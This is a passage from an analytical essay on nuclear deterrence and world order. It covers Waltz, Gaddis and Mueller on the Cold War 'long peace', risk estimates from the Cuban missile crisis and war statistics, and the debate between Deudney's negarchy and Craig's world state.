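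If the missiles are instead on submarines that the enemy cannot find, A's first strike no longer disarms B. A then loses 100 if it strikes and nothing if both wait. If B strikes, A loses 100 whatever it does. Waiting is therefore never worse than striking, and it is better if there is any chance that B will wait.

The two states bought different weapons, and each now has a selfish reason to leave the other alone. No authority brought about this change. Hobbes thought a sovereign was needed to punish attackers, but here the victim can punish them itself.

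The result also holds if the submarines are slightly imperfect. If counterforce weapons would let A cut its losses from 100 to 95 by striking first, A should still wait unless it is more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming. There is still a danger that somebody becomes that sure by mistake.

### Waltz's two causes of peace

Waltz thought two changes since 1945 explained the peace. One was bipolarity, a world with only two great powers. In 1978 the Soviet Union paid for over 90 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending and the United States for about 60 per cent of NATO's, so neither depended much on its allies. Each also knew who its main enemy was and did not have to guess which side a third great power would join. Waltz believed wars often come from miscalculation, and that two powers watching each other miscalculate less than five or six would.

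The other change was the bomb. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although each thought they were evenly matched. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States knowing it could win only through a run of unlikely events. Leaders take such gambles when defeat looks distant and limited. A leader facing nuclear weapons does not need a precise estimate of the enemy's strength, because it hardly matters whether he would lose two cities or ten. Waltz added that a country with a good deterrent does not need to conquer its neighbours for safety, which removes one old reason for war.

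He took this reasoning further than most people would. He expected the world to have ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states eventually, and he thought this would be safe if it happened slowly. He found it odd that people predicted a violent nuclear future after a peaceful nuclear past. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), he called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace" and denied that a failure of deterrence would necessarily lead to Armageddon.

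Waltz had been much more pessimistic when he was younger. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he traced war to anarchy itself and wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". An essay on the website E-International Relations also quotes his line from the period that war will be "perpetually associated with the existence of separate sovereign states", and argues that his earlier and later positions are incompatible. They are not quite incompatible, because anarchy can permit war in general while fear of retaliation prevents a particular war. In 2000, Waltz still held that nuclear weapons had not changed the anarchic structure of world politics.

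The word "perpetually" is harder to explain away. If sovereign states always end up at war sooner or later, nuclear-armed ones will too. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave reasons to expect this. He argued that armed forces, as organisations, have their own routines and biases, which produce accidents and misjudgements that no rational leader would choose. The Arms Control Wonk post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls Sagan's debate with Waltz an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time.

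According to the E-International Relations essay, Waltz changed his mind because thirty years had passed without a major war. If so, his later view is only as strong as the evidence from those thirty years.

### Bull, Gaddis and rules without a ruler

Fear of retaliation explains why neither superpower launched a deliberate attack, but the two also exchanged ambassadors, kept some promises and avoided certain provocations. Hedley Bull described such a society of states in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). In his view, common interests hold it together, along with institutions such as diplomacy, international law, the balance of power, the special role of the great powers, and even war. Foreign diplomats are safe from arrest, for instance, mainly because every government has its own diplomats abroad.

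In Bull's account, the great powers managed their relations with one another and used their weight over weaker countries to give world affairs some central direction. The account could therefore cover both the arms talks and the pressure on countries like South Korea, but Bull still denied that this amounted to government. That seems right for the superpowers' own relationship but too gentle for South Korea, since a country that has to cancel a purchase it wanted is doing more than following the customs of a society.

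The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the "long peace" in a 1986 article. In a passage that International Policy Digest reprints, he called the Cold War the century's longest period of stability among the great powers. He knew that the period included devastating wars in Korea and Vietnam. An essay on E-International Relations explains that by "peace" he meant a stable system, not an absence of violence.

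Gaddis listed several causes. The world had two great powers, which were far apart and hardly traded with each other, so they had few direct quarrels. Nuclear weapons made leaders pessimistic about how a war would go, whereas the leaders of 1914 had been hopeful. Satellites, which the United States had used since 1960, let each government see that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. Both governments cared more about surviving than about spreading their ideology. They also came to follow unwritten rules. Each left the other's sphere of influence alone and avoided direct combat with the other's troops. Both put up with awkward arrangements, such as West Berlin's position deep inside East Germany, because trying to change them was dangerous.

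Fear of war could explain why states kept to these rules, even if the rules could look like a faint form of government. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the United States wanted them out but did not intervene, as the rule about spheres required. President Eisenhower did not want to fight the Soviet Union over Hungary, and he would have had that reason to hold back even if nobody had ever noticed a pattern, so the rule was hardly what stopped him.

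With so many causes and only one Cold War, it is hard to tell which of them were needed.

### Mueller's case against the bomb

The political scientist John Mueller (1988), in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the peace would probably have lasted without nuclear weapons. World war was already appalling before the bomb existed, and the Second World War had killed some 50 million people. Mueller blames that war, which came despite memories of the First, on a few countries that still wanted territory. After 1945 only the United States and the Soviet Union could have started another world war, and both had come out of the last one with about as much as they wanted. Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism through revolution and subversion rather than by invading strong countries.

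Stalin also knew how much American factories could produce. During the war the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots. If he had seized Western Europe, he would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains and no way to stop the Americans from mobilising and counterattacking.

Mueller distinguishes crisis stability, in which each side can survive a surprise attack and hit back, from a more general stability, in which neither side wants to fight. The United States could attack Canada at any time without fear of punishment, yet Canadians don't worry that it will. The two countries fall in the table's middle column, but *p* is close to zero, so neither needs submarines to deter the other.

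Some history supports him. In 1962 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range warheads than the United States, and many were on bombers or on missiles that stood in the open. The Soviet force was closer to the middle column than to the right-hand one, yet no American president tried to destroy it. Waltz could answer that even a doubtful chance of losing a few cities would deter anyone. That may well be true, but then deterrence needs much less than a secure second-strike force and is harder to tell apart from the ordinary fear of war that Mueller describes.

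Mueller compares a repeat of the Second World War to a jump from the fifth floor and nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth. The fiftieth is more frightening, but anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will jump from neither. The analogy is unconvincing because leaders in a crisis are mostly deciding how much risk of war to accept to get something they want, and they accept less risk when the war would be worse. A president might accept a 5 per cent chance of another conventional world war to keep West Berlin, but not a 5 per cent chance of losing New York, Chicago and everything between them.

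The Second World War had also been much worse for some countries than for others. Mueller notes in a footnote that American consumer spending rose by 12 per cent between 1939 and 1944. A repeat would have horrified people in Moscow, but people in Kansas might have found it bearable. Nuclear weapons meant that Kansas could be attacked too, so they probably did make American leaders in particular more cautious. Mueller accepts that they would also help if someone like Hitler came to power, or if an unusually bad crisis broke out in Central Europe.

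Stephen Walt's *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* falls somewhere between the two positions. Walt taught deterrence theory for years and still accepts its core logic, but he now doubts that nuclear weapons changed politics as much as the theorists expected.

If Mueller is right, the long peace is still a case of order without government. But it would be weak evidence that bitter rivals can live with terrible weapons, which is what people usually cite it to show, because on his account the two superpowers had little to fight about.

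### No ruler, but how safe?

None of these writers finds a government over the superpowers, but that doesn't settle how safe the peace was. People who want a world state are too quick to conclude that peace without one must be fragile, as are opponents who conclude that the peace must have been sturdy because it lasted.

Having a government does not guarantee peace. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most widely used data on war include 38 wars between states since 1946, with an average of 93,334 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, with an average of 20,858. That makes about 3.5 million deaths in wars between states and 4 million in civil wars. All of those civil wars happened in countries that had a government or had recently lost one. Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* just after a civil war, would have said that these governments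 were weak. That is a fair reply, but it means that having a sovereign is not enough unless the sovereign is strong, and a world state could also fall apart.

Survival alone does not prove much either. The great powers of Europe had gone 43 years without fighting one another when the First World War began in 1914.

### October 1962

Waltz cites the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that nuclear weapons make people careful. He asks why Kennedy and Khrushchev would fight when they could win so little and might lose everything. The first histories of the crisis, many by people who had worked for Kennedy, also described a well-managed victory. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, Morgan (2023) traces how historians have since come to see it as a "dangerous draw", reached after a good deal of misunderstanding, a late compromise and some luck.

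Khrushchev had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and an American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to attack, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Fear clearly helped keep the peace during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2020), Sherwin says that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted war, and that the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, had scared Khrushchev into believing the Americans were about to start one. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, persuaded Kennedy that diplomacy could work. But Sherwin also credits what Dean Acheson, whose committee had produced the 1946 plan for an atomic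 authority, called "plain dumb luck."

The best-known case happened on 27 October, when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and the crew had no contact with Moscow. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes some of the crew. Lieutenant Vadim Orlov compared the experience to sitting in an iron barrel while someone beats it with a sledgehammer. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might already have begun. "We'll hit them with everything we've got!" he said. In Orlov's account, another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down, and the submarine surfaced.

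Fear of retaliation could do little to restrain Savitsky, because it works on people who think they can still avoid a war, and he suspected that one had already started. In the right-hand column of the table, a state that is certain of an attack loses 100 whatever it does, so it has nothing to gain by waiting.

In *Facing Nuclear War*, Richard Ned Lebow and Benoît Pelopidas (2023) use counterfactuals to study the crisis, changing one plausible detail, such as who was on board a submarine, and asking what would have followed. They conclude that the risk of unintended escalation was higher than most people assume. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) examines how the French experienced and later interpreted the crisis, and disputes the idea that the mere presence of nuclear weapons frightens people into caution. If he is right, nobody can count on future leaders being as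 scared as Kennedy and Khrushchev were.

Deterrence may also have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev sent the missiles partly because his long-range forces were so far behind those of the United States. Lebow and Janice Stein argued in an earlier book that nuclear deterrence delayed the end of the Cold War rather than bringing it about. *We all lost the Cuban missile crisis* revisits that conclusion twenty years later.

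If Savitsky had fired his torpedo, a world war would not necessarily have followed. On the same day, a Soviet battery in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without orders from Moscow and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb the battery if this happened, but Kennedy held off. He might have shown the same patience after losing a ship. Nobody knows the odds, but if there was a one in three chance that Savitsky would fire and a one in five chance that the leaders would then lose control, the submarine created about a 7 per cent chance of nuclear war that afternoon.

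So fear and luck probably both helped prevent war. The two leaders looked for a way out because they were afraid, and they were lucky that none of their subordinates started a war before they found one.

### What 77 years can prove

Hostile states have had nuclear weapons since the first Soviet test in 1949, and in those 77 years there has been no nuclear war. For several levels of risk, the table gives the chance of going 77 years without a nuclear war, and the chance of at least one in the next hundred years if the risk stays the same.

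| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 93 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 46 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 10 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2 per cent | 99 per cent |

The record is strong evidence against the view, held by some in 1949, that nuclear war was likely within a decade or two. It favours an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent only by about two to one, because the chance of having no nuclear war over the period was 93 per cent at the lower risk and 46 per cent at the higher. Someone who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely should now put about two-thirds on the lower one. Averaging over both, that person should still put the chance of a nuclear war in the coming century at 27 per cent.

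The two estimates imply very different time horizons. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* suggests treating a risk of 0.1 per cent a year as a horizon of about 1,000 years, and a risk of 1 per cent a year as about 100 years. Waltz's optimism fits the longer horizon well and the shorter one badly, but 77 years is too short to tell them apart with any confidence.

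The real risk varied over time. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president had put the chance of war over Cuba between one in three and even. One in three is as much risk as forty years at 1 per cent a year. Kennedy may have overestimated the danger, but a few weeks like that could account for most of the risk of the Cold War.

Near misses are also evidence about the yearly risk of war. If one in ten turns into a war, a yearly risk of 1 per cent implies about eight near misses in 77 years, and a risk of 0.1 per cent implies fewer than one. Historians know of several candidates besides Cuba, so this would favour the higher estimate and could easily cancel the two-to-one advantage of the lower one. Admirers of deterrence will answer that the true figure is more like one in a hundred, because frightened leaders nearly always pull back. Then even eight near misses would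 be compatible with a low risk. The dispute about Cuba therefore matters more to the estimate than the number of peaceful years does.

### Whether war has declined

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) tests the long peace against 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. They range from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to more than 16 million in the Second World War. Their sizes follow a power law, a pattern in which most cases are small and a few are enormous. Clauset calculates that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could pass many of these people without meeting a giant, and likewise a long period without an enormous war does not show that such wars have ended.

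Clauset counts a war as large if it is in the top quarter by battle deaths, with at least 26,625. Large wars began about once every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether luck could explain the drop, he kept the wars' start dates and repeatedly drew their sizes at random from the historical list. In 62 per cent of these simulated histories, there was a period at least as peaceful as the years after 1940, although the underlying risk had not changed. By the same model, there is a 43 per cent chance in any century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

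He also calculated that the peace would have to last about another hundred years before luck became an unlikely explanation. In the Nautilus interview *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with information about who fought and why might lower the figure.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The rate of large wars halved, but the test would need another century of data to distinguish a real improvement from luck. Clauset himself says that the rules may have changed, though probably not dramatically. His data also include every war between states, even those like the Iran-Iraq war that Waltz did not claim nuclear weapons would prevent.

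The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a bleaker conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019), written largely against Steven Pinker's argument that violence was declining. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he finds that, leaving out the two world wars, the typical rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. By this measure, states started conflicts unusually often in the decades when the superpowers were deterring each other. Fear may have restrained Washington and Moscow in their dealings with each other, but it did not make states in general more reluctant to use force.

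The decline in violence that Pinker describes looks clearer when he divides deaths by the world's population, which has grown enormously. Clauset thinks this is a mistake unless wars grow with population. Otherwise, a baby boom in Canada would make a war in Yemen count as less violent.

Braumoeller was most frightened by how easily wars grow. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated that a war with over 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming as deadly to combatants as the First World War. Assuming fifty wars a century, he estimated about a 13 per cent chance that one would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity in battle. He explained that leaders don't like to lose, so they escalate in steps that each look reasonable. Clauset and colleagues similarly found, in yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008, that a war was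 about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as ten times less deadly. Civil wars tended to become less deadly once they were very large, but wars between states did not, although there were only 22 of those to study.

Waltz had predicted the opposite for nuclear states, which he expected to back down as the stakes rose. These data can't really test his prediction, because almost none of the wars were between nuclear states. The clearest exception is the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan around Kargil. It stayed small, which fits his prediction, but it also broke the rule that nuclear states do not fight each other.

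Braumoeller did find that countries in the same international order, such as the Western alliance after 1945, seem to fight each other less, at least for a while. But he also found that such orders make war between one order and another more likely, and he gave the Cold War as his example. American leadership may well explain why France and West Germany stopped fighting. Fear is still the best explanation anyone has offered for the peace between the two blocs, though that peace also depended on Arkhipov's restraint.

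## 1995 to 2024: the theory of negarchy and its critics

Waltz and Gaddis explained how two hostile superpowers could refrain from attacking each other without a higher authority over them. Daniel Deudney thinks this is too risky to rely on permanently. He also distrusts the obvious alternative, a world state, because one strong enough to disarm every country could also oppress them all. Since the 1990s he has been working out how states could restrain one another without anyone in command, an arrangement he calls negarchy. Campbell Craig, who wants a world state, argues that negarchy cannot work.

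### Two dangers

Deudney draws on republican political thought, an old tradition about how citizens can govern themselves without a master. In *The Philadelphian system* (2009), an article that came out in print in 1995, he claims that republicans understood security better than realists do. Realists worry about attack by other states, while republicans also worry about despotism at home, because people who submit to a despot to escape violence are still not safe.

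His book *Bounding Power* (2007) builds a general theory on this. According to Takashi Inoguchi's 2008 review, the theory starts from the idea that people are secure when something restrains violence. Geographical barriers or a lack of advanced weapons can provide that restraint, but sometimes people have to build it themselves. Two tribes armed with spears and separated by a mountain range have little need for a treaty. If both get aircraft, the mountains no longer protect them, and they need some other restraint.

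Deudney calls this ability to do each other great harm "violence interdependence". He thinks that as weapons reach further and destroy more, the area that needs a common government grows. In Craig's summary of the history behind this claim, states kept getting bigger to cope with destructive technology, until the Second World War overwhelmed countries the size of France or Germany and left two continent-sized powers. Nuclear missiles can destroy even those, so nothing smaller than the whole planet is now large enough. Deudney credits the novelist H. G. Wells with seeing, before almost anyone else, that technology was making the world interdependent.

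The ability to destroy one another does not by itself create a need for a common government, as Mueller's example of the United States and Canada shows. Deudney's argument also needs the premise that, given enough time, some government will turn hostile or make a terrible mistake. The events of October 1962 make that plausible, but don't show when it would happen. Deudney told an interviewer in 2016 that we should expect either a catastrophic war or an exit from anarchy. Neither has happened, though the superpowers have been able to destroy each other since the 1960s. But his prediction had no date, so he could still say in any given year that one of them was coming.

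### The American union before 1861

Deudney's main historical example of negarchy is the "Philadelphian system", his name for the United States from the drafting of the Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 to the outbreak of the Civil War in 1861. The union had no monopoly on legitimate violence, so it was not a state in the usual sense, but its members had given up too much of their freedom of action to be a system of independent states.

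The Constitution shows how this worked. Each state kept its own militia and appointed its officers. Without the consent of Congress, no state could keep regular troops or warships in peacetime, make an agreement with a foreign power, or go to war unless it was invaded. The federal government could call out the militias to enforce its laws, but Congress could not fund an army for more than two years at a time. In 1860 the regular army had about 16,000 men in a country of 31 million. Deudney calls this kind of arrangement co-binding, because each party accepts limits on itself in return for limits on the others.

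In November 1832 South Carolina declared the federal tariff void within its borders and began raising volunteers to defend the decision. President Andrew Jackson threatened to send the army, and Congress authorized him to do so. But Congress also lowered the tariff, and South Carolina backed down the following March. Because both sides had armed men, neither could simply give the other orders, and they ended up bargaining.

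Secession and the Civil War ended the system 28 years later, and more than 600,000 soldiers died. The union had lasted 74 years, slightly less time than hostile states have now had nuclear weapons. It also did badly by Deudney's standard of protecting people from violence at home, because nearly four million Americans were slaves in 1860.

The precedent shows that an order between anarchy and an ordinary state can last for decades among members who have armed forces. It is much weaker evidence that enemies can build one. The thirteen original states had fought a war together and mostly shared a language, and foreign empires on their borders gave them a reason to stay united. Deudney accepts that the union owed something to special conditions of time and place. The other case writers cite is the system linking the United States with the industrial democracies after 1945, which The National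 Interest's *In Our Own Image* describes as a second American refashioning of political order. That system also united friends, and it formed against a common enemy.

The American union also had some central government, with a president, courts and tax collectors who could deal with citizens directly. Inoguchi describes Deudney's version of republicanism as a way of combining anarchy and hierarchy in different degrees at different levels. That description fits the United States before 1861 better than the idea of an order with nobody in command.

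### How nuclear weapons blocked the road to a world state

In the past, one group would grow stronger than its neighbours and conquer them. The kingdom of Qin did this in China, defeating six rivals between 230 and 221 BC and uniting them in a single empire. Anyone hoping for a world state could once imagine it forming the same way.

Deudney thinks nuclear weapons give the world a strong reason to leave anarchy but block the usual way of leaving it, which was conquest. A strong country may be able to destroy a weaker one that has nuclear weapons, but it cannot conquer it without risking its own destruction. The spread of other weapons also makes it harder to subdue a population. States sometimes united for protection against an outside enemy too, but the world as a whole has no outside enemy. Climate change and similar dangers are poor substitutes because they are mostly unintended effects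 of what everybody does.

A few people had wanted to try this while it was still possible. According to Deudney, the American writer James Burnham proposed that the United States use its early monopoly on the bomb to destroy the Soviet Union quickly and then form a world government. This went further than Russell's ultimatum, and both became impossible once the Soviet Union had its own bombs.

Conquest may become feasible again. Deudney's claim depends on no country gaining a large enough military advantage, and he says only that such an advantage is unlikely to return on Earth. He is more worried about space, where he thinks very large orbital structures would either require a world government or lead to one, and that government might be extremely hierarchical. Craig raises the possibility that the United States could overcome its rivals' deterrents by combining accurate nuclear weapons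 with missile defences. Lieber and Press have argued that such an advantage is becoming technically plausible. Their work doesn't show that any president would gamble on it, but it does mean that conquest is ruled out only as long as retaliation remains likely.

Deudney gets around the obstacle by questioning whether a world government has to be a world state. States have armies and strong central command largely because they face other states. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so he thinks it could do without most of this. Wells had pictured a similar world government, organised by function and federal in form, with no single authority at the top.

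### Lengthening the fuse

In Global Governance Forum's *Daniel Deudney on Humankind's Nuclear Predicament* (2023), Deudney compares a nuclear-armed country to a house full of dynamite with short fuses, whose owners have authorised somebody to light them in certain circumstances. Most of his remedies either lengthen the fuses or prevent anyone from lighting them alone.

One of them, in *Bounding Power*, is a global agency that would hold part of the launch codes. A president who wanted to fire a missile would have the national part of the code and need to ask the agency for the rest. The agency would release its part only if the request met certain criteria, perhaps including proof that the country was under nuclear attack. The agency could not launch a missile itself because it would lack the national part. This arrangement closely resembles the business partners' two-key safe.

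The scheme has two difficulties. First, an enemy planning an attack would have every reason to begin by destroying the agency, or to bribe or threaten its staff, so a country that relied on the agency might doubt that it could retaliate. If the agency kept its codes in many places to solve this, more people would be able to release them. Second, a country owns its missiles and knows how they work, so with a few months of effort its engineers could probably replace the agency's lock with their own. The scheme would therefore restrain a leader in a sudden crisis much better than it would restrain a government that had been planning a war for a year.

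Deudney's 2024 chapter goes much further, proposing a nuclear union in which no member could deploy nuclear weapons and the union's own bodies would have almost no armed force. Realists think of states as billiard balls, hard objects that knock into one another. Deudney says nuclear weapons have turned states into eggs, which need an egg carton rather than a bigger billiard ball.

The union would begin with fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs are made of. Deudney estimates that the world's supply would roughly fill a school basketball gymnasium. Governments would make a full inventory, stop producing plutonium, and shrink the stocks. They would then dismantle their deployed weapons but keep the means of rebuilding them, in hardened sites with air and missile defences. The sites would be alike in every country, and members would monitor each other's. Some deterrence would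 remain because attackers would know that their victims could rearm, but no leader could start a nuclear war because of a false alarm. Deudney wants the union to be a confederation with an explicit right of withdrawal.

Other measures deal with the danger from one's own government. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made the states that own them more secretive and more like monarchies, because one person can decide to use them. In his union, several people would have to agree before the weapons were used. States would change their constitutions in parallel to require this, and courts anywhere could try officials who broke the rules. Weapons laboratories would be open to outsiders, an idea he takes from the physicist Niels Bohr. Leaders would take oaths to the union at regular ceremonies. Deudney suggests that they might also occasionally set off a nuclear weapon in a remote place and watch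 from the minimum safe distance.

### An unfinished project

Deudney's position is more cautious than the claim that the Cold War order was a partial government. In a passage that Craig quotes, Deudney writes that the arms control project, "if completed", would bring states out of anarchy without creating a world state. In 2016 he said that arms control was already putting his alternative into practice, and that the only question was whether it could go far enough and fast enough. In 2024 he still called the state system "near anarchic".

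He thinks the treaties made nuclear war less likely, but he doesn't say that the superpowers had reached negarchy or were living under a government. Anyone who claims either has to support it with evidence from the historical record.

Whether the Cold War was a negarchy depends on what counts as a mutual restraint. If fear of retaliation counts, it was a negarchy from the moment both sides had a secure deterrent, and so was nearly every balance of power in history. The word would then add nothing to "anarchy". Deterrence discourages each side from attacking but leaves it able to attack, whereas a two-key lock on a safe prevents either business partner from taking the money alone. Deudney speaks of "authoritative" restraints, which suggests that he wouldn't count fear by itself.

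By this standard, the Cold War treaties fall in between. They required governments to destroy missiles and forbade them to build defences, and a government that changed its mind would need years to rebuild the missiles or build the defences. But each side kept sole control over the use of its own arsenal, and no outsider held part of a launch code.

### Craig's objections

Craig and Deudney each published an article on the question in the same journal in 2019. Craig quotes Deudney's article, so his is the reply, but Deudney had already answered some of Craig's points because they were not new.

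Craig first argues that if arms control leads towards Deudney's world order, powerful international bodies should have appeared by now, and none has. He concludes that institutions restrain nuclear states no more than they did sixty years earlier. He is right that no body ever had custody of the superpowers' weapons or could give them orders, but he overstates how little has changed. Sixty years before he wrote, there were no limits on missile defence, no inspectors at missile factories and no agreed reductions. Since then, the Soviet Union has torn down a radar that it had spent six years defending, and the United States has given up tests that it wanted to carry out. Craig's objection works against anyone who says that negarchy already existed, but Deudney doesn't say that.

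Craig's next objection is that any such regime would mean American rule. Stalin had asked in 1946 who would run an atomic authority, and Craig thinks that question matters more than the design. Only the United States has the resources and influence to set up the order that Deudney wants. Craig quotes a 2012 paper in which Deudney and John Ikenberry, a scholar of international order, hope for the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". Russia and China will not join a regime with that aim. If they stay out, they keep their arsenals, and the members have to stay armed against them. Craig says this would be much like the world we have now.

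This objection works well against the 2012 paper but less well against Deudney's 2019 article. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, reports that Deudney bases his case there on every state's interest in physical survival, whatever its ideology. Soviet and American officers also inspected each other's bases under the INF Treaty, which shows that inspectors don't have to be neutral or all American. The Soviet Union was not a liberal democracy when it agreed to this.

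Craig could have made a better objection, which is that joining Deudney's union would require much more political change in China and Russia than in France, even if its terms left out liberalism. Each member would have to divide the decision to use nuclear weapons among several people and let foreign courts try its head of state. A democracy might find this uncomfortable. An authoritarian ruler would have to let other officials refuse his orders to use nuclear weapons, and they might then start refusing other orders.

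### Cheating

Craig's best objection is that states could cheat. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and a few of them could decide a war if nobody else had any. A regime that promised to abolish them would have to find every one and stop anybody from building more. Craig thinks this would take so much power that the regime would become a hierarchy, whatever its founders intended. Deudney is right that a world government would have no foreign enemies, but it could still have an enemy among its own members. Alexander Wendt, whose definition of a world state Craig uses, calls violence by rogue great powers the key problem for any world government that falls short of a world state.

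Inspection has to improve as disarmament proceeds, because the same act of cheating goes from trivial to decisive as the number of warheads falls. If two rivals agree to keep 1,500 warheads each and one secretly keeps 50 extra, it gains only about 3 per cent. If they agree to keep none and one hides 50, its rival has nothing. But there is a limit to how accurate inspection can get. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb. If a country has 100 tonnes and its records are wrong by 1 per cent, a tonne could be missing, which is enough for 125 bombs.

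Deudney's answer to cheating is the stored capacity to rebuild. Suppose nine countries join his union, each with ten hardened sites, and one of them reveals 50 hidden bombs. Even if every bomb destroys a site, the other eight countries still have 30 sites and can rearm. This would probably deter a surprise attack. It would offer less protection against blackmail, because the cheat could threaten cities during the weeks or months before anyone else had a bomb. A false rumour of cheating could also start a race to rebuild, in which each country feared being last. This would again be what Hobbes called anticipation, though it would unfold more slowly than a missile attack.

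Craig's world state would also have trouble finding the missing tonne. Its advantages would be the right to search anywhere and its own weapons to punish a cheat, but those powers could also make it a tyranny. Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall apart. Craig says he takes the danger seriously and that it is better to build the world state and think of ways to stop it becoming tyrannical, though he doesn't offer any. Earlier advocates had proposed many checks and balances, but Deudney reports that none seemed strong enough to rely on.

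| | Deudney's nuclear union | Craig's world state |
|---|---|---|
| Who has nuclear weapons | Nobody, but members can rebuild them | The world state alone |
| What happens to a cheat | Other members rearm, and courts try the officials | The world state uses force |
| Whether a member can leave | Yes | Not with nuclear weapons |
| Worst outcome | A race to rearm | A tyranny with no rival to check it |

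Craig has the better argument about cheating under complete disarmament. But he has not shown that mutual limits are useless on the way there, since a treaty that leaves each side with hundreds of warheads can tolerate some cheating. This only partly helps Deudney, because the most practical version of his proposal would change the least: members would still depend on their own weapons, and so would remain in anarchy as he defines it.

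### Which of them states would accept

Deudney has the stronger argument about what governments might agree to. He wrote in 2019 that they are far more likely to accept verified cuts in their weapons than to create and arm a central body. Craig asks whether the United States would ever disarm under a regime full of Russian and Chinese officials. That's a good question, but it counts even more against a world state, which would also have Russian and Chinese officials and would hold all the nuclear weapons.

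Craig replies that if the danger is urgent, the great powers have to compromise, because they all face it. In 2019 he thought American predominance offered a chance to do this, but he doesn't explain what would persuade them. Inoguchi similarly complains that *Bounding Power* doesn't make clear how the world is to reach its new government without bloodshed or imposition. He asks how anyone will persuade the nuclear states to give up their weapons, and whether the United States will lead the way. Deudney has since suggested that countries without nuclear weapons could begin with the education and the ceremonies and then put pressure on the others. The nuclear states would lose nothing if they ignored this.

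Deudney and Craig have both considered whether it would take a nuclear war to bring about reform. New international bodies followed both world wars, and Deudney used to hope that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock governments into reform. By 2016 he was less confident and thought that using one might lead to more arms racing and more nuclear use. Craig insists that the compromise has to come first, because a full nuclear war might leave only a few survivors to make it.

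### Wendt's inevitable world state

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Wendt argues that people and groups struggle to make others recognise them as equals. A state that another can attack with impunity lacks that recognition, so it keeps struggling. War meanwhile becomes more destructive, which makes every arrangement short of a world state unstable. Wendt expects the world to move from a system of states to a society of states, then to collective security, in which all members defend any victim, and finally to a single state with a monopoly on legitimate force. Deudney had claimed only that global integration was probable.

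Lewis-Jones asks whether a world state would arrive in time, even if Wendt is right that one is inevitable. If it were certain to form in 150 years and the yearly risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent, the chance of getting there without a nuclear war would be about 22 per cent. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, it would be 86 per cent. Inevitability should therefore reassure only people who already think the present order is fairly safe, and they have the least need of a world state.

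Lewis-Jones also quotes a critic, Shannon, who wrote in 2005 that by treating the outcome as inevitable, Wendt draws attention away from the choices that could make it possible. Another weakness of the thesis is that no evidence so far could count against it. A treaty between the superpowers can be read as a step toward a world state, and their withdrawal from it as a sign that the present stage is unstable.

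### Why governments keep the weapons

Lewis-Jones argues that the whole debate is incomplete because Craig and Deudney both say that nuclear weapons threaten every state's survival and that states want to survive, but neither explains why governments that understand the danger haven't acted on it. He has no doubt that the danger is real. His evidence includes a set of war games about Taiwan by an American think tank and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties.

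His explanation is "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. NATO, for example, declares that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. Drawing on the political scientist Jennifer Mitzen, he argues that a dangerous rivalry can become a routine that gives a country its sense of identity. He concludes that survival cannot be the reason governments practise deterrence. He wants them to move to "common security", in which states seek safety with their adversaries rather than against them.

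The conclusion doesn't follow, because a country that disarms alone may be in more danger than one that stays armed, even if all of them would be safer disarmed. Each government can therefore keep its weapons purely to survive, and together they can endanger everybody. Hobbes described the same trap without referring to identity. Self-image may still help explain particular cases, such as Britain, which has kept its own bomb through decades of American protection.

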